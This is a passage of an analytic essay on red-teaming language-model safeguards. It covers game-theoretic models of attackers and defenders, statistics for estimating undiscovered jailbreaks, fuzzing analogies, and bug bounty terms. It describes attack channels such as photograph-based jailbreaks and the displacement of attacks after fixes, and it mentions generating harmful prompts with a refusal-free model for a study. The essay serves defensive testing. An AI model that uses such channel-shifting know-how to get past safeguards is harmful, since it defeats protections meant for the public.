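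A cautious gatekeeper could refuse to run a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, and few customers need one. The same paper points out that a gatekeeper need not classify every plan, as long as it admits the ones it must and rejects the ones it must not. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) warns that excluding doubtful cases can also reduce safety, because safety may depend on some of them. Security staff made a similar complaint about Fable 5's classifier.

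Majumdar and Chavan's result is compatible with these limits because their developer keeps changing the defence, so each version can miss some attacks even though every individual attack eventually stops working. If the set of attacks is finite, however, their assumptions imply that some version stops them all, which contradicts any claim that every possible version misses an attack in that set. Vassilev extends his argument to models that accept prompts of limited length, and makes the more practical point that nobody has the resources to test every string that would fit. He also recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies, which is the process Majumdar and Chavan describe.

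### Testing the assumptions against practice

The assumption about discovery is the hardest to meet. If the testers of a publisher's chatbot type all their attacks, they have no chance of finding one that requires sending a photograph. That attack will still work after 10,000 rounds, however many other exploits those rounds remove.

Occasional tests may not be enough either. Suppose testers have a 1/4 chance of finding the photograph attack in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, because they spend less and less time on photographs. Although they never stop testing photographs entirely, the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. If the chances were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would almost certainly find it eventually, because those chances add up to infinity, unlike the first series. Majumdar and Chavan therefore warn that having a testing method available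 doesn't ensure that a team uses it enough.

Even in a heavily tested channel, testers who keep using similar methods may have almost no chance of finding some attacks. For example, Wang and colleagues' first repair nearly stopped the attacker that had prompted it but barely slowed an outside method.

Reports of real attacks can fill some of these gaps, and they count as discoveries in the model, but the model's guarantee doesn't cover harm done before the fix.

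The assumption that every fix works depends on what counts as working. For a model whose answers vary between attempts, Majumdar and Chavan allow a developer to treat an attack as fixed once its success rate falls below a chosen threshold. A developer could therefore meet the assumption and still be vulnerable to anyone who kept repeating a "fixed" attack, unless the developer also limited the number of attempts.

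Later updates can undo fixes, so the developer also has to check that earlier fixes still work. Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping two growing collections, one of attacks that every new version of a filter must block and one of harmless requests that it must allow, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything. They built a small demonstration of such checks in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. These checks can confirm that a filter handles the stored examples correctly, but covering a whole family of attacks would require a precise definition of the family and an argument that the filter blocks every attack in it.

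### How attackers respond to better testing

A developer doesn't have to remove every exploit if searching for one takes more effort than attackers expect it to be worth. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg game, in which the developer first commits to how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees this commitment and then decides how much effort to put into searching.

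Both sides race to find the same weakness. If the developer finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker does, the exploit keeps paying until the developer repairs it. The attacker pays for the search in advance, whoever wins. With a as the attacker's effort, r as the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and m as the developer's rate of discovery, the attacker wins with probability:

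ra ÷ (ra + m)

The attacker's expected profit is this probability times the exploit's value per unit of time times the average time before repair, minus the cost of the effort.

The table uses the paper's illustrative values, in which r is 1, a working exploit is worth 4 per unit of time, repair takes one unit of time on average, and each unit of effort costs 1.

| Developer's rate of discovery | Attacker's best effort | Chance of a break-in | Attacker's expected profit |
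|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When the developer's rate of discovery rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker works harder. The attacker would probably beat a slow developer anyway, so extra effort makes more difference against a faster one. As the rate rises further, the likely reward justifies less effort and eventually none. The chance of a break-in falls throughout, so an increase in probing after a developer improves its testing doesn't show that the testing has failed.

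Faster repair also discourages attackers, because it shortens the time in which they can profit. In the second row, cutting the average repair time in half would reduce the chance of a break-in from 50% to 29%. The attacker gives up completely once the developer's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold (4 in this example). Reaching that threshold may cost the developer more than the break-ins would, in which case it does better to accept some risk.

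These values don't come from real attacks, so they show only how the incentives work. The game also covers a single opportunity, and an attacker who gives up earns nothing and drops out, so the game can't represent displacement. Suppose we added a rival provider whose model offered the attacker an expected profit of 0.50. In the third row, staying is worth only 0.34, so the attacker would attack the rival instead, and the first developer's break-ins would fall to zero.

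### Do software flaws run out?

Software developers have found and fixed flaws for decades, so their records offer a rough test of whether the supply runs out. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If the supply in a particular version were running out, discoveries should have become rarer as that version aged. Rescorla found no statistically reliable decline and could not rule out a constant rate. Data on a larger set of flaws suggested that the supply of undiscovered flaws halves about every 2.5 years at best, and biases in the data probably made even that estimate too optimistic.

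Finding and fixing a flaw is less useful when a program has many others. If a program has 10,000 flaws and attackers will find a random 100 of them, a flaw that a tester fixes has a 1% chance of being one they would have found. Publishing the fix also tells attackers about the flaw before many users have installed the update. Rescorla concluded that the evidence didn't show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, and suggested putting more of that effort into faster patching and recovery.

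The argument about publication applies less to a hosted AI model, because the developer can change it for every user at once without publishing the exploit. Rescorla accepts that fixing flaws privately might be worthwhile. But if a model has very many jailbreaks, testers and attackers may still rarely find the same ones.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), a reply to Rescorla, analysed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. Ozment later added a note that the decline in its flaws began later and was slower than he had first estimated. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) updated the analysis, following 15 versions over 7.5 years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities it studied, 87 were present in the first version. The developers fixed 55 of these during the first seven release periods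 and 29 during the last seven. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years.

Neither side could measure how hard people were searching. Fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking, and reports could stay steady while flaws became scarcer if searchers were becoming more skilled. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because the additional people produced more fixes, or because there were more flaws to fix and the work required more people.

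Later evidence favours a slow decline in vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both, although the newest versions may look safer than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. New code showed no such steady improvement, so each release could add new vulnerabilities. One in ten OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years.

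OpenBSD had favourable conditions for running out of flaws, because at least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied was unchanged from the first. A developer that replaces its AI model gives testers much less time with each model. If a model's weaknesses had a half-life of 2.5 years and the developer replaced it after six months, testers would have found only about 13% of them. Testers have found some jailbreaks in hours, so the real figure could be much higher for the weaknesses that are easiest to find. Some weaknesses also recur in different models, so work on an old model can help protect its successor if the developer carries the fixes over. Majumdar and Chavan call for long-term studies of AI systems to track whether fixes work, how far they generalise, and how often later updates undo them.

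## How can testers judge the risk in channels they have not tested?

Testers can use a record of past attacks to roughly estimate how often they would find new exploits if they kept testing the same way. The record gives no estimate for a channel they never tried, and the only way to get one is to test that channel.

### Exploits found only once

Suppose testers of the detective publisher's chatbot have recorded 200 successful attacks and sorted them into families, such as quizzes, role-play and ciphers. Twelve of these attacks are the only ones in their families. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next successful attack will belong to a new family by dividing the number of these single cases by the total. Here that is 12 ÷ 200, or about 6%.

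This works because each recorded attack can be treated as if it came after the other 199. For 12 of the 200 attacks, none of the others belongs to the same family, so 6% of the attacks would have come from a family new to someone who had seen all the others. The next attack has about the same chance of coming from a new family.

The estimate is slightly too high on average. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true chance that the next report would reveal a new bug averaged 27.7%.

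A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that holds however common or rare the families are. With 200 attacks, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the testers could say with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 42%. They would need more than 10,000 successful attacks to reduce the margin to 5 points. The formula gives a worst-case margin, and the usual error is smaller.

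The 6% also applies only to successful attempts. If the 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new family is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. Neither figure measures how many families remain or how much harm they could do.

The estimate depends on how the testers group their findings and whether they keep duplicates. If they treat every prompt as its own family, all 200 appear once and the estimate is 100%. The same happens if they delete duplicates. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore warn against using a list with one entry per bug, which a bounty tends to produce if it pays only for new exploits.

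### What a clean record shows

Testers may have no successes to sort. If 1,000 independent random attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a system with a 0.3% rate would block all 1,000 only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

If the true success rate were at the 0.3% limit, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers would need about 3 million failures in a row to lower the limit to one in a million.

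The limit also applies only to attacks chosen in the same way. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 combined components from one toolkit, so their failure limits the success rate of other random combinations from that toolkit. An attack that uses a different technique could still work every time.

### When each attempt changes the next

Software engineers have studied what happens to these estimates in fuzzing when the tester learns. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats it like an ecologist's search for new species.

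Even when a fuzzer finds no bugs, it can record which routes each input takes through the code. Testers can use the number of routes seen only once to estimate the chance that the next input takes a new one. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug would also count as new, so this chance is an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

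The calculation assumes that the fuzzer chooses inputs in the same way throughout. But many fuzzers keep any input that reached new code and try small changes to it, much as a red-teamer develops a near miss. Each result affects what the fuzzer tries next, which introduces an error called adaptive bias into the estimate. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular bug rises during such a campaign, so estimators built for random testing greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusted them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety she thought she already had.

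There is no simple correction. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three estimators, adapted to this kind of fuzzing, on eight programs. One underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other two overestimated it, typically by a factor of 30 to 70.

Red-teamers' estimates can also be too high or too low. After a week of practice, a tester's chance of succeeding on the next attempt is higher than their average success rate so far. But a tester who keeps reusing one quiz trick will record hundreds of successes in the same family, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate even though just as many families remain undiscovered.

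A fuzzer can detect when an input takes a new route through the code, but testers have no comparable map of a language model that would show every new jailbreak as a new route. Even for ordinary software, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool. The estimate would not cover an attacker with a newer AI model than the testers had.

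### Forecasting from failed prompts

A prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. Two prompts might both fail in a test even though one would work once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability.

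Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a batch of prompts rises predictably as the batch grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000. If p is the best prompt's success rate, this tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by three quarters. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for the best prompt in 100,000 is a success rate of about 2%, though nobody has tested that many.

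To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and several models, the share was 72%. About a third of those forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, but a smaller test that sampled full answers also gave accurate forecasts.

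The method can reveal a risk that ordinary tests miss, because harm can occur even when no single prompt reliably causes it. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

However, the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. The forecasts could help a developer predict what will happen when many more people send similar text, but not what will happen when someone sends a photograph. Jones and colleagues note that automated search can also fail by searching the wrong attack surface.

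### How a fix changes the estimate

Suppose 150 of the testers' 200 successes used the quiz trick, and the publisher blocks it completely. Fifty successes remain, including the 12 that were the only ones in their families. The chance that the next success belongs to a new family is now about 12 ÷ 50, or 24%.

The chance has quadrupled because new families make up a larger share of successes once the fix removes the familiar ones. The fix created no new weakness and no attacker changed behaviour, but someone who looked only at the findings could easily mistake this for displacement.

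A real fix may also change how the remaining attacks work, which would make the old record a poor guide to the new system. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare some bugs to closed doors, because users can't reach the code behind them until someone repairs the bug. If the chatbot crashes whenever it receives a photograph, nobody can use photographs to get endings out of it, but repairing the crash opens that channel. Each estimate therefore applies to one version of the system.

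Testers cannot calculate the risk in a channel they have never tried, because they have no results from it. If nobody has attempted a photograph attack, the test record would be the same whether the attack always works or never works.

### A test design across channels

To detect displacement, a developer has to measure each channel the same way before and after a fix, then compare the results with what real attackers do.

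Testers should first list the channels, with the number of attempts on each and the date of the last one, so that they can at least see which channels are untested. The list should include photographs, files, connected tools, fine-tuning and second accounts, and developers should add new features to it before releasing them.

The team then reserves a fixed share of its attempts, perhaps a fifth, for channels that nobody has attacked recently. It should set the share in advance, because testers otherwise tend to return to channels where they have just succeeded. Majumdar and Chavan add that automated tests, human teams and reports of real attacks miss different weaknesses, so it helps to use more than one on each channel.

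After every change, the team reruns old exploits, including in channels where they previously failed. A new team then attacks each fix, since the original team may keep returning to attacks it knows. Fixes to the Go program KataGo held up far better against earlier attackers than against a newly trained one.

A fresh team might also be more skilled. The developer can separate skill from the effect of the fix by randomly assigning half of the new testers to the old version and half to the new one, without telling them which they have.

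The log should record effort as well as successes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tracks how many jailbreaks testers have found after each additional strategy. Two models might both comply with 60% of harmful requests after ten strategies, but if most of the jailbreaks came at the first strategy for one model and at the ninth for the other, the second model would take far more work to break.

Measuring testers' effort requires some judgement. Cunningham and colleagues asked bounty participants how long each jailbreak took to develop. They counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because others might have been using the free access for something else. This threshold is sensible, but it could exclude a skilled tester whose attacks the classifiers rarely blocked.

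Testers also have to check that reported successes are real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated scorer that counted refusals as jailbreaks because they quoted the harmful phrase. It also estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, such a scorer would report about 306 successes, and only 9 of them would be real.

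### A two-channel example

Suppose the publisher's testers make 800 text attempts and 200 photograph attempts before the publisher fixes the text channel, and the same number of each afterwards. The publisher also counts real readers' attempts to get endings, including failed ones.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' successes by text | 80 of 800 (10%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
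| Testers' successes by photograph | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Readers' attempts by text | 1,000 | 400 |
| Readers' attempts by photograph | 100 | 300 |

The photograph weakness existed before the fix, and testers found no sign that the fix made it worse. But readers now try photographs three times as often. If attempts in an unaffected comparison channel stayed level, as the displacement quotient would require, the increase is good evidence that the fix displaced some attacks.

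If readers succeed as often as testers, their successes by photograph rose from about 5 to 15, while those by text fell from 100 to 4. The total fell from about 105 to 19, so the fix was worthwhile even though some attacks moved to photographs.

If the testers had not set aside a fixed share of their attempts for photographs, they might have made 40 photograph attempts before the fix and 600 after it. At the same 5% success rate, 2 attempts would have succeeded before the fix and 30 after it. The publisher could have concluded that photographs had become much more dangerous, when only the number of attempts had changed.

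The samples are still small. If the fix had raised the success rate for photographs from 5% to 10%, a standard statistical test with 200 attempts before the fix and 200 after would have detected the change only about half the time. The testers would need about 2,200 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%.

### How programme terms direct testers

Bug bounties let participants choose their methods, but the terms determine which discoveries earn money. Four examples are Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the expanded biology bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in July, and the security bounty described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

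| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to set biology questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI biology, April | One prompt that answers five biology questions from a clean chat, using GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | $25,000, for the first success |
| OpenAI biology, July | A universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge; only GPT-5.6 counts after 27 July | $50,000 |
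| OpenAI security, November | Software vulnerabilities, with extra money for testing newly launched features | $172,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI's April terms concentrated effort on one model, one app and one subject. A participant who jailbroke GPT-5.5 through another product couldn't claim the main prize. Only the first success earned the full $25,000, so later participants had less reason to report the same jailbreak, even though the Good–Turing estimate depends on duplicate reports.

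Anthropic gives participants free access to its latest model and current classifiers, so they can test each fix when it arrives. But it pays only for novel jailbreaks, so someone who finds that an old one works again may earn nothing. Retesting therefore remains mainly Anthropic's job. Participants also need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for weaknesses shared by several companies' models.

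Of these terms, OpenAI's bonus pools for new features come closest to reserving a share for untested channels. Its new loyalty scheme tends to do the opposite because it pays larger bonuses to established researchers than to newcomers. Few participants earn anything near the top reward. The news site DIGIT reported that OpenAI's security bounty had recently paid about $591 on average, before the November increase.

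Some channels have had little bounty money. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) noted that Google's bounty programme accepted several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks. Contests can fill some gaps. One example is the relaunched Gray Swan competition, which Kahn describes as designed for the era of AI agents.

A contracted team gives the developer more control than a bounty program does. The developer can pay the team for failed attempts and tedious retests, and assign it to a channel that no bounty hunter has tried. But the developer also decides what to leave untested, and a team that is rehired for every launch may test the same way each time.

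Government institutes can test several companies' products as well as open-weight models, as the UK AI Security Institute has done. They are therefore better placed than any single developer to compare the providers a blocked attacker might turn to. Much of their published testing concerns severe misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so less harmful misuse probably gets less attention. The institutes also depend on developers for detailed access to a system's safeguards.

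### Does wide testing waste effort?

A team with a limited budget could reasonably object that testing a neglected channel takes time away from testing the most dangerous one. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in automated red-teaming. With fixed computing power, a system may have to rely on a few highly effective strategies to increase its coverage, which makes its attacks less diverse.

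How much a team loses by testing more channels depends on what it would have found by spending the same attempts on the main channel. Suppose each text attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding the most important remaining text exploit, and each photograph attempt has a 1% chance of finding an equally harmful one. If the team spends all 1,000 attempts on text, it has a 99.3% chance of finding the first exploit and no chance of finding the second. Moving 200 attempts to photographs lowers the first chance by about one percentage point, to 98.2%, and raises the second from zero to 86.6%.

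The objection is stronger if the text exploit is rare and much more harmful. If each attempt had a 0.05% chance of finding it, moving 200 attempts away from text would lower the overall chance of finding it from 39% to 33%. If it could also do more than about 14 times as much harm as the photograph exploit, the team should keep all its attempts on text.

Such a large difference is unlikely when both channels lead to the same model with the same permissions, because a photograph of a dangerous question can produce the same answer as the typed version. It is more likely when one channel leads only to a weaker model or one without tools. The reserved share should therefore go first to neglected channels that reach the most dangerous abilities.

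The team usually won't know these probabilities in advance, so it makes sense to start with a small test. If 300 random attempts on a neglected channel all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of that kind of attack below about 1%. The team can then decide whether a lower limit is worth more attempts.
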